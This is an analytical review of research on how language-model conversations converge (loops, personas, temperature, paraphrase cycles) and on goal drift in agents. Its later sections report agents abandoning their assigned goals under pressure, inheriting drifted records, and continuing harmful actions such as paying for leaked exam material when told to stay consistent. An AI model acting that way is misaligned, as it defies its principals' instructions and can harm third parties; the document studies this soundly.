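If the rival's endpoints were an exact copy of the model's own, $D$ would equal $W$ and the score would be 2. Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus all score below 2, which means the nearest rival's endpoints are on average closer to the model's center than the model's own endpoints are. This happens because the nearest rival in each case is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are very tightly grouped. The groups could still be distinct, since a 384-dimensional embedding has many directions in which they might differ, but the score is not evidence that they are.

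Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model and measured how distinct the groups were with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. The score was only 0.066. Random labels almost never scored as high, so the grouping is real but weak. Grouping by topic scored −0.032, but this comparison means little because they had already subtracted the topic averages.

Two further checks bear more directly on agreement. When both instances had the neutral role of "discussant", their paths still separated by model, so the assigned sides did not cause the separation. Ko and Geiping also ran selected debates three times, a small version of the urn test, and the repeats ended in similar regions. However, the evidence consists of plots for a few models, and the repeats shared a topic and an opening.

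If every debate were heading for one region, debates on different topics should grow more alike, but the evidence for this is mixed. By the final turn, the spread across topics had shrunk in Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 but had grown in the other five models, reaching 2.6 times its initial size in Claude Opus. Part of this growth may be an artifact of how similar the opening messages are across topics. Six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, which suggests that this turn is an opening message shared across models. Because these messages all follow a similar pattern, the initial spread may be artificially small.

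The shared opening would also explain why the paths start together. If a model wrote in the same distinctive style throughout, its path would leave the common starting point and its endpoints would form a group, even if the conversation didn't converge on anything. An embedding alone cannot easily rule this out. A second embedding model produced the same broad picture, which makes a quirk of the first unlikely, but both results could reflect a fixed writing style.

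Ratings of the messages make a fixed style a less likely explanation. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate the messages' traits, and many changed a great deal during the conversations. In Claude Haiku's messages, the share of commentary on the conversation itself rose from 7% in the first three turns to 48% in the last three. In GPT-4o mini's, social pleasantries without any argument rose from 2% to 51%. The models began fairly alike on these traits and then diverged, which a fixed style would not produce.

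Nearly all the models shared some changes, especially a rise in agreement. These changes could come from the debate format or from similar training, and comparing models cannot separate those causes, so the differences between models are more informative.

The models also differed in how much they copied. In the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so verbatim reinforcement may have helped keep their endings stable. The overlap reached only about 0.2 in Claude and Grok. Claude Haiku still had a very recognizable ending, so a recognizable ending doesn't require heavy copying.

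Ko and Geiping also asked the instances after every turn how much they agreed with statements about the topic. When the instances had no assigned sides, each model settled at its own level. Grok stayed fairly supportive of the proposals, and Claude Haiku stayed a little below neutral. Runaway feedback would have made their opinions steadily more extreme, but this did not happen. A prior with moderate feedback fits these results better, at least for opinions.

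### When two models pull unequally

If training fixed the endpoint completely, a model would finish in the same place whoever it talked to. Ko and Geiping therefore also paired different models. For a model A with partner B, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the endpoints that the two reach with copies of themselves, and $m_A$ the endpoint that A reaches with B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

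A pull of 0 means that A did not move towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved all the way. Average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Across 17 comparisons, mixing models brought the two endpoints closer by 24% on average, ranging from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved its partner more than the partner moved it in all five of its pairings, although the result against Qwen could be chance.

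These numbers probably overstate the influence. The endpoint $s_A$ varies from run to run, and a line drawn from an off-center endpoint towards B's region leads partly back through A's own center. Another run of A with a copy of itself would therefore also tend to lie some way along that line, and the formula would register a pull that no partner had exerted. The more a model varies between runs, the more yielding it would appear. Ko and Geiping tested movement away from the line against ordinary variation, but not movement along it. (GPT-4.1 nano's high average also rests on a single partner.)

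The trait ratings, though, support a real influence from the debate partner. Models commented on the conversation an average of 15 percentage points more when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves. In a debate about banning cell phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had really tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to write in a similar way.

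So a partner's text can steer a conversation away from a model's usual ending, more easily with some models than others. Training seems to affect both how a model's conversations tend to end and how easily a partner can change that.

### The prompt that forbade frameworks

The February 2026 forum post that collected the OLMo farewells covers more models, with much less data on each. Most models ran for 30 turns from each of five openings, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" GPT-5.2 kept designing systems and procedures. Grok 4.1 Fast ended in cosmic word salad, with coinages such as "GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS". Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 questioned each other's honesty until they were exchanging only blank messages. These are qualitative descriptions of five conversations per model, so they can show a striking tendency but not how often it occurs.

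The five openings are also similar in that they all invite the instances to go wherever they please, and one reader found them "hippie-ish". If a model ends up in the same place from all five, the similar openings may be the reason.

The author therefore tried telling GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. The instances first asked each other about bouldering and training goals. They moved on to why difficulty grades differ between gyms, then drafted scripts for explaining this to strangers, and finally repeated "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other word for word. They were already producing optimized little tools before they started repeating themselves, so the repetition cannot have caused that habit.

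In another test, the system prompt listed nine rules against GPT-5.2's habits, including bans on designing protocols or frameworks, numbering its versions, writing code, using decision trees and discussing how AI systems think. The conversation began on the topic of people whose days are full but somehow unsatisfying. By turn 22, one instance was offering a menu of categories and asking for a two-word reply, which it would use to pick "one single ten-minute move". At the end, the other was setting rules for drafting a paragraph, including a "three-sentence rail".

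The opening messages contained no examples of the habit, but the prohibition itself mentioned protocols, frameworks and decision trees, and those words may have primed the model. The runs therefore don't establish that the habit can appear without earlier examples in the context. A prompt that asked for relaxed conversation without naming anything to avoid would remove this doubt. When the author combined the prohibition with the climbing topic, the model stayed on climbing in all three runs, but it analyzed falls as chains of failures, much as an engineer might.

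In another test, one instance played a human user. Two Grok instances then discussed spreadsheets, fantasy football and video games, using more and more capital letters and emoji. Two Claude instances traded hearts and drawn-out goodbyes. The role changed what the models talked about, but much of each model's manner stayed the same. This suggests that the setup may determine a conversation's subject, and training its style, although one or two transcripts are weak evidence.

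A larger experiment could measure these contributions together by running ten models from ten unrelated openings, with ten conversations for each combination, and estimating how much of the variation in endings is associated with the model, the opening or neither. A large share for the model would support the training explanation, while a large share for the opening would point to the prompt. Wide differences between repeats of the same combination would mean that chance differences early in a conversation persist.

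### Checkpoints of one model

Models differ in size, data and design as well as in training method, so it is hard to tell which of these causes a difference in their conversations. The forum post's OLMo experiment avoids much of this problem by testing checkpoints (saved versions) of 32-billion-parameter OLMo models at successive stages of post-training.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After 1,000 steps, the instances recited bullet points about being helpful, with an ever longer chain of postscripts ("P.P.P.P.S. I'm ready whenever you are!"). After 6,000 steps they could write whole paragraphs, but in all five runs they repeated the same paragraphs to each other verbatim. The next stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Conversations then became more varied and included programming tutorials and a fantasy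 story whose plot advanced. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, early checkpoints discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300, four of five runs had dwindled to messages such as "(Just being. Together.)"

The author suspected that long conversations push a model back towards its behavior before post-training. The early checkpoints fit this idea, because they repeated themselves as untuned models do. But the checkpoints ended in different ways, whereas they should have ended in much the same way if all of them had fallen back to that behavior. With five runs per checkpoint, small differences mean nothing, but a change from verbatim loops in all five runs to a developing story is hard to attribute to chance.

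It is unknown which part of post-training matters. Refusal training alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Kong and colleagues found that conversations stayed narrow in models fine-tuned to refuse less.

The checkpoints also make it harder to treat training and feedback as competing explanations. Instances at every stage read and continued their own output in the same way, but only at some stages did they fall into exact repetition. In the linear model, training had apparently changed both the feedback strength $a$ and the bias $b$. Swapping checkpoints in the middle of a conversation could show how much the accumulated text contributes. If a later checkpoint took over one of the paragraph loops from step 6,000 and soon wrote something new, the loop would have depended on the earlier weights. If it kept repeating, the text would have been enough to sustain the loop without those weights.

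## What temperature can and cannot show

Changing the temperature is much easier than swapping checkpoints mid-conversation, which changes the weights but keeps the text. Its effects suggest a quick argument that repetition loops and personas have different causes. Loops mostly disappear at high temperature, while personas seem to persist. If one process caused both, a higher temperature should remove both.

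The premise is roughly right. Farid's small models stopped looping by temperature 0.9, while the conversations that Kong and colleagues ran stayed narrow at 1.2. In *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026), a language model writes the life of a simulated person day by day. Raising the temperature to 1.0 left the repetition of action categories over five-day windows at about 96%, and repetition first reached 90% on day 9 instead of day 11. Only the mix of events changed, with one category of work rising from 27 events to 45 and family care falling from 63 to 42.

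The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a single unlikely token can end a loop but can hardly change a persona.

### Why noise breaks loops and spares personas

A 20-token loop continues for another cycle only if the sampler repeats all 20 tokens. The probability of this is $0.99^{20}=0.82$ if each token has a probability of 0.99, and $0.95^{20}=0.36$ if each has a probability of 0.95.

A persona depends on totals over many tokens. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a wistful message are markers of wistfulness, such as "harbor" or "gentle", compared with 3% in a neutral message. A 400-token message would then contain an average of 20 markers if wistful and 12 if neutral. If the tokens are independent, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which is 4.4 for the wistful message and 3.4 for the neutral one, so a single message can be misleading. Over ten messages, the average counts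 are 200 and 120, with standard deviations of about 14 and 11, so the noise in individual tokens has largely averaged out.

Temperature also changes the averages. The next table shows the effect in the simplest case, where every token is a choice between two options.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each loop token | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Loop survives one cycle | 82% | 15% |
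| Markers in a wistful message | 20 | 75 |
| Markers in a neutral message | 12 | 60 |
| Standard deviation of the markers | about 4 | about 7 |

The loop nearly always breaks at temperature 2, but the two kinds of message remain about two standard deviations apart. (With a real vocabulary the markers would not multiply like this, because most of the extra probability would go to thousands of unrelated tokens.)

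Suppose the model now writes wistfully whenever the last ten messages contain more than 160 markers, and neutrally otherwise. At temperature 1, chance alone would rarely move the count across that threshold, so the wistful voice would persist for a long time. The loop and the persona would then both be self-reinforcing, but moderate noise would still destroy only the loop.

Part of the contrast comes from measuring loops strictly and personas loosely. Farid's experiments with GPT-2 showed that text without exact loops can still be very repetitive. Even at high temperature, repeated words stay in the context and can keep reinforcing themselves. So if a persona persists without loops, that shows only that it doesn't depend on verbatim loops.

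If a loop disappears at a higher temperature, that doesn't show that its cause has gone. Pipis and colleagues examined a trace in which their small student model got stuck on a competition problem. They cut the text just before the final loop and had the larger teacher model continue it, again with greedy decoding. The teacher did not get stuck and made substantial progress. Since the text and the decoding were the same, the difference must lie in the weights. This was a single trace, but swapping the model gives better evidence about causes than changing the temperature does.

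Temperature is more useful for ruling out sampling noise. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of three agents discussed open-ended ideas. Some groups had a leader, and others consisted entirely of senior researchers. The groups without a leader produced more diverse ideas at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), so their advantage did not depend on one particular amount of randomness.

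### Paraphrases of paraphrases

An experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, seems to show that self-reinforcement doesn't always fade at high temperature, which would weaken the quick argument. They gave a model a human-written text and asked for a paraphrase, then for a paraphrase of the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. In the standard setup, each request contained only the latest version. The texts were 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences, and the eight models came from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and GPT families.

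The wording began to alternate instead of moving further from the original with every round. In one example, GPT-4o-mini's seventh version of a sentence about the filibuster began "In this way" and called the filibuster a "safeguard". The eighth began "In this manner" and called it a "protection". The ninth went back to "In this way" and "safeguard".

To measure this, Wang and colleagues used a normalized edit distance $d$, which is 0 for identical texts. If $\bar d$ is the average distance between each version and the one two rounds before it, their score is

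$$\tau=1-\bar d$$

A score of 1 means that every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A direct paraphrase typically differs from its source by a distance of 0.68, which would be a score of about 0.32. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. The better evidence for a cycle is that the odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the even-numbered ones.

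Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperatures of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 | Versions differ more, but still alternate; nonsense at higher temperatures |
| Random choice among four prompts | Still alternate |
| Four different models taking turns | Still alternate |
| Prompt asking for varied words and sentence structure | Score falls from 0.80 to 0.67 |
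| Synonyms substituted in 5% of the text each round | Score falls from 0.77 to 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions in 5% of the text | Score falls from 0.77 to 0.66 |
| Words swapped in 5% of the text | Score falls from 0.77 to 0.62 |
| Model also sees the previous version | Three-step cycle |
| Random or least likely candidate kept | Weaker alternation |

Similar patterns appeared when the models polished, simplified or translated a text, or switched it between formal and informal style. But translation and style switching alternate between two instructions, so the tasks themselves produce part of the two-step pattern.

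Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, partly because each new version became easier to predict from the previous one as the rounds went on. If they are right, self-reinforcement can persist at a higher temperature, so the quick argument fails.

Their attribution is doubtful, though, because the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured requires copies to accumulate in the context. When a model in the standard setup writes the ninth version, it can see the eighth but not the seventh, so it cannot be copying the seventh. More likely, each model has a few wordings it prefers for any given content, and switches to another when asked to change the current one. The three-step cycle supports this, because the model could see two earlier versions and avoided both by writing a third, whereas copying would have made the visible wordings more likely. The cycle also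 persisted when four models took turns, which suggests that these models share many of their preferences.

A result from cognitive science makes this reading more plausible. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains that if each Bayesian learner in a chain learns only from the previous one's output, the chain converges to the prior that the learners share. The starting point stops mattering because each step discards the history, whereas a conversation that keeps its whole history can preserve early accidents. The paraphrase chains are therefore better evidence about training than about feedback from accumulated text. They are also weak evidence about drifting themes, since a paraphrase is supposed to keep its meaning.

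The temperature result is weaker than it looks. By default, Wang and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable. Suppose the most probable paraphrase has a 20% chance of appearing in any one draw. It then appears at least once in ten independent draws, and is selected, with probability $1-0.8^{10}=89\%$. If a higher temperature halves its chance per draw to 10%, it is still selected 65% of the time. If the temperature runs kept this default, the selection undid much of the added randomness.

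Temperature made a clear difference in a similar experiment. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a Llama model repeatedly translated 30 news articles between English and French. Near temperature zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly over the first two rounds and then stabilized. At temperature 1.0, accuracy kept falling, so the articles cannot have been settling into a fixed cycle.

### Temperature also affects an inferred persona

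Inferring a character from context depends on temperature, as self-reinforcement does. If inference did not, a persona that persisted at high temperature would at least point towards inference, and the quick argument could be repaired.

In the earlier example, the model gives a poetic persona A a weight of 0.9 and a plain persona B a weight of 0.1. A mentions the stars with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so the model mentions them with probability 0.58. At temperature 1, the average weight of A stays at 0.9. At any other temperature, the sampler no longer draws from the probabilities that the inference assumes. If the temperature acts directly on the choice of whether to mention the stars, the chance of a mention becomes

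$$q(T)=\frac{0.58^{1/T}}{0.58^{1/T}+0.42^{1/T}}$$

This is 0.656 at $T=0.5$ and 0.540 at $T=2$. A mention still raises the weight of A to 0.931, and a message without stars still lowers it to 0.857. The average next weight is therefore

$$0.656\times0.931+0.344\times0.857=0.906$$

at $T=0.5$, and

$$0.540\times0.931+0.460\times0.857=0.897$$

at $T=2$. These changes are tiny, but they accumulate. Applying the same rule to every message, until one persona has taken over completely, gives the last column of this table.

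| Temperature | Chance of mentioning stars | Average next weight of A | Conversations that end with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.906 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.900 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.897 | about 80% |

A low temperature favors whichever persona is already more likely, so it can amplify a bias even when the inference is perfect. A high temperature makes the rarer persona appear more often and slows convergence. Once A dominates, the average message at temperature 2 adds only about a quarter as much evidence for A as it does at 0.5. One persona still eventually takes over at temperature 2.

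An inferred persona and one reinforced by its own markers would both outlast the loops, so we can't tell from a persona's survival which kind it is. In a real model, temperature acts on individual tokens, so it could make a trait either more or less common.

Some evidence suggests that persona effects change with temperature. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), agents with assigned personas had to agree on how to label texts. Higher temperature made first-round agreement less likely in every model. In three of the models, it also weakened the effect of mismatched personas on whether the agents agreed later. However, the experimenters assigned these personas, so the result may not apply to personas that emerge during a conversation.

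### Why gibberish looks uniform

A test of persistence at high temperature also needs a measure that still works at that temperature. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the distances between passages fell to a few hundredths at temperature 2, when much of the text was gibberish. To check that embedding distance tracks meaning, they had two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rate the similarity of 200 pairs of passages without seeing the distances. More distant pairs got lower ratings, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. But every pair came from the baseline conversations at temperature 0.9, so the check does not cover gibberish.

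A simple calculation shows how random text can look uniform. Suppose that the embedding of a long passage is roughly the average of the embeddings of its parts. Suppose also that each part's embedding has a component common to all the text and a random component of the same length, unrelated to that of any other part. Two individual parts then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. In an average over $n$ parts, the random components mostly cancel, and the similarity between two passages is

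$$s_n=\frac{1}{1+1/n}$$

With 20 parts per passage, the similarity is 0.95 and the distance is 0.05. In coherent text, the parts of a passage share a topic, so their differences from other passages don't cancel out. Real embedding models are more complicated, but a tiny distance can result from too much variety as well as too little.

In round 187 of a conversation transcript at temperature 2, DeepSeek-V3 wrote about "resonance-rapture" and "a helix of quiet static breathing glyphs". The grammar had broken down, but the mystical voice was still recognizable.

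The temperature setting is also a poor guide to how random the text is. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 open models with several samplers. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p kept at a typical step from 2 to about 90,000. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, which takes far more tokens when the probabilities are flatter. They compared this with top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose scores lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature divides the gaps between scores and the standard deviation by the same number, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

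A judge model scored the openings of stories that the models wrote at temperature 2. Openings written with top-p, top-k or pure sampling scored between 1.0 and 2.0 out of 10, while those written with top-nσ scored 5.1, close to the 5.2 that top-nσ scored at temperature 1. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model working as a coding agent at temperature 2 solved none of 100 problems with top-p and 51 with top-nσ.

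Top-nσ kept only one token at a typical step, so there was no randomness in the choice of token at that step. A persona that persisted at temperature 2 under top-nσ would therefore have been exposed to very little extra randomness, and a loop could still lock in, as it can under other kinds of truncation.

### What a better test needs

A fair test would sample without truncation and only at temperatures where the text stays coherent. That range is narrow. In longer coding tasks, the Qwen agent solved 46% of problems with pure sampling at temperature 1 and none at 1.5. The loops in Farid's small models disappeared between 0.3 and 0.9, however, so an experiment may not need to go above 1. A judge could score successive stretches of each conversation for coherence, as Roush and colleagues did, and researchers could then compare conversations with similar scores. Roush and colleagues count a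 text as healthy only if it is coherent and doesn't end in a loop, but here researchers would need to count loops separately because they are one of the outcomes.

Even then, temperature would not show what sustains the persona. For that, researchers could let a conversation settle, rewrite its earlier messages and have the model continue. One version would remove the repeated wording and keep the traits. Another would keep the repeated phrases in an otherwise neutral voice. The explanations predict different results:

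| Earlier messages | Copied words sustain the persona | Traits in the text sustain it | Training alone sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| New wording, same traits | Weakens | Persists | Persists |
| Same phrases, neutral voice | Persists | Weakens | Persists |

This test wouldn't separate inference of a character from feedback between ideas, since the middle column covers both. The last row would also be hard to construct, because a phrase like "the quiet harbor of our dialogue" conveys much of the voice by itself.

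The paraphrasing results also suggest that, if models share favored wordings, a model that rewrites the messages may reintroduce the repeated phrases or add its own style. Researchers would have to measure the overlap after rewriting, and preferably have several models or human writers do the rewriting.

No published study appears to have combined these controls. The closest is probably *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of long sessions with coding agents. When an agent's context fills up, the software compacts it by replacing much of the history with a shorter version, which removes a lot of the wording but keeps the substance. To see whether the model's persona had changed, the researchers copied the context at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy. In a fresh chat, a model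 might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer fitted the usual assistant, and the researchers compared this score with the one after meaningless filler of the same length.

Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average drift changed by only −0.03 points. This is weak evidence that the drift doesn't depend on exact wording, because the average drift was itself only 0.165 points. Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 points as no meaningful effect, so compaction could have removed almost half of the drift and still counted as having no meaningful effect. Other judge models also disagreed about whether the average drift was above or below zero.

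Two other findings are more informative. The drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and then declined slightly. It should have grown if accumulated text had been reinforcing itself. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects also produced about as much drift as the real history, but the filler did not. The kind of text in the context therefore seems to matter more than the particular history, which fits inference better than copying.

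The study did not vary the temperature, though, and the models often continued sessions written by another model. In those sessions, the context did not include the model's own earlier wording, so the results can't show how strongly a model reinforces a persona it wrote itself.

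## Whether agents' goals shift by copying or by inference

Goal drift occurs when an agent's actions stop serving its objective. A coding agent that says it likes Python after hours of work has changed how it talks, but it may still be doing its job. Goal drift can have three causes. The agent may be repeating its earlier actions, it may have adopted the objective those actions imply, or the original instruction may have lost influence as the context grew.

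Suppose an agent is told to maximize profit, but its record shows it buying shares in a solar company every quarter. Buying them again would fit all three causes. Then the solar company buys a loss-making coal plant, so its shares serve neither profit nor the climate. The agent can also buy shares in a profitable oil company or an unprofitable wind company.

| What has happened to the agent | What it buys now |
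|---|---|
| It repeats earlier actions | The solar company |
| It has adopted a low-emissions goal | The wind company |
| It has lost the instruction and has no other goal | Whatever the model buys when nobody gives it a goal |
| It still follows the instruction | The oil company |

Goal-drift experiments usually offer the agent only two kinds of option, one for each goal, so copying an action looks the same as adopting the goal it serves.

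### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage the portfolio of a fictional firm. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it toward the other goal but didn't order it to change. Once an agent gave in, it received approving articles.

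If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that goes into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run, the drift score is

$$GD=\phi_b-\phi_e$$

or zero if the difference is negative. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximize profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With a plain instruction to minimize emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. An added reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

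The reminder was not enough when the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a drifting investment in 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase lasting 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens.

Arike and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the drift. To test distance from the instruction, they replaced the profit phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. To test pattern-matching, they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. The more nonsense the context contained, the higher the drift scores, and the models that had drifted most before again tended to score highest. They conclude that pattern-matching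 is the main cause, but most of the correlations were not significant, and they call this evidence only suggestive.

The nonsense test is evidence of copying, because random strings imply no goal for an agent to adopt. But an agent that replies with nonsense cannot trade, so it receives the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that these models can copy a useless pattern, but not whether they would copy a record of sensible trades or infer a goal from it.

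At the end of the hardest runs, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini usually named something close to the competing goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini may have adopted a new objective, or it may have inferred a goal from its trades, which were still in the context when it answered.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior doesn't fit neatly with either copying its past actions or adopting the profit goal. Without outside pressure, it returned almost perfectly to buying low-emission stocks, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of the stocks from that phase it failed to sell. If it had adopted the profit goal or was repeating its purchases, it would have bought more of those stocks. It may have been repeating its habit of holding them.

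### Does the instruction fade?

The idea that instructions fade comes from earlier work on chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to be joyful and one to reply in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a program. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own prompt noticeably less within eight rounds.

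The tested copy also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could not see. This new behavior must have come from the partner's messages, so a fading instruction alone does not explain it. The tested copy could have repeated joyful words from those messages or inferred that the conversation was joyful, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a turn and dropped sharply between turns. They note that this shows only that fading attention and drift occur together. They then tried a partial causal test called split-softmax. If $\pi$ is the share of attention on the system prompt, the method changes it to

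$$\pi'=\pi^k,\qquad 0\le k\le 1$$

and scales down the attention on everything else. With $k=0.5$, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The 70-billion-parameter model then followed its instructions better, at some cost to its score on a general knowledge test. So more attention to the instruction helps, but it could help against drift from any cause, just as a reminder would.

The distance test by Arike and colleagues used a single message as filler, so if attention falls mainly between turns, the test would have missed most of the decline. It is good evidence against an effect of the number of tokens alone, but testing the effect of turns would require many short, neutral exchanges.

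More recently, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that as the context grew, agents attended more to their earlier replies and less to the system prompt. Much of the attention to earlier replies was position-matched, meaning that the tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended to tokens around the tenth position in old ones. They then compared ways of limiting the history across eight tasks, including mazes, games and online shopping. One was periodic clearing, in which the history grows to twelve rounds before the system cuts it back to the latest one.

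| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

The numbers are average scores. Position-matched attention, where an agent attends to tokens in the same position in its earlier replies, is probably the most direct sign of copying in agents so far. However, an agent's replies often share a fixed format, so tokens in the same position tend to serve the same purpose, and attending to them could just help the agent keep to the format. Clearing the history removes the text to copy, but it also removes old mistakes and clues about the writer's character. Each task had only one goal, so the results concern stale actions rather than changed goals.

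*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. Keeping only the latest turns reduced the effect in Gemma3 12B, and asking models to check their work did not fully remove it. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurs regardless of model size but disappears when models reason before answering. Copying and inference could both explain self-conditioning. A model that copies should repeat the same kind of mistake, while one that infers that the writer is careless should also make new kinds.

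Instructions can disappear entirely as well as fade. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, lists the compaction of old context as a cause of goal drift because it can silently erase material. The survey also describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop, but these breakdowns did not clearly correlate with the context filling up.

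### Taking over another agent's record

If an agent's own record causes its goal to drift, another agent's record might do the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models in the same trading simulation. Over 30 quarters of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift. They then continued a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. In a second test, the newer models took over with instructions to maximize profit after GPT-4o-mini had pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 quarters and traded for ten more. In a third, each model continued its own record after the researchers edited the system prompt to reverse its goal.

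| Model | Record of drift under pressure | Record with a temporary goal | Own record, goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Recovers | Switches |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Some drift remains | Switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually finds the goal but follows it poorly | Some drift remains | Switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually drifts further | Some drift remains | Switches |
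| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually finds the goal but follows it poorly | Some drift remains | Usually switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift remains | Some drift remains | Fails to switch |
| Qwen3-235B | Usually drifts further | Some drift remains | Fails to switch |

Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in all three tests. Resistance does not seem to come simply from obeying system prompts. When a user openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it drifted in most of the other tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user but had no trouble with a reversed goal.

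"Some drift remains" can also mean something milder than a changed goal. In the test with a temporary goal, most models identified the new goal and spent new money correctly, but failed to sell the old stocks. When all the money is invested, Menon and colleagues' score equals the share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks. For example, if an agent inherits 100 in the wrong stocks, correctly invests 10 more each quarter, and prices don't change, half the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks after ten quarters, for a score of 0.5. An agent pursuing an equal mix of the two goals could get the same score.

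The record of drift under pressure probably also includes praise for GPT-4o-mini's trades, because the simulation sends messages of praise once an agent drifts. The newer models could have inferred from this praise that the fund's stakeholders wanted those trades. Removing the praise and keeping the trades would show whether the trades alone are enough to shift the models' goals. All the runs also continued the same GPT-4o-mini simulation, so one unusual record could have affected every model.

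Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over a record produced under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that the task was simpler or that the models' own values affected the result. Another possible reason is that an agent can re-sort a queue in one step but needs several sales to unwind a portfolio of old investments.

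### Continuing a harmful course

A record of harmful actions is a harder test of whether an agent will adopt an objective, because the record conflicts with both the model's training and its instruction. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which the agent had already taken three harmful actions, such as paying for leaked exam material. The model then chose whether to report the problem, refer it to a reviewer, continue or escalate.

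With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful option. When one added sentence required them to stay consistent with the strategy in the record, they chose a harmful option in 91% to 98% of scenarios. When the record contained three safe actions instead, the same sentence led to harmful choices in at most 8% of scenarios for any model.

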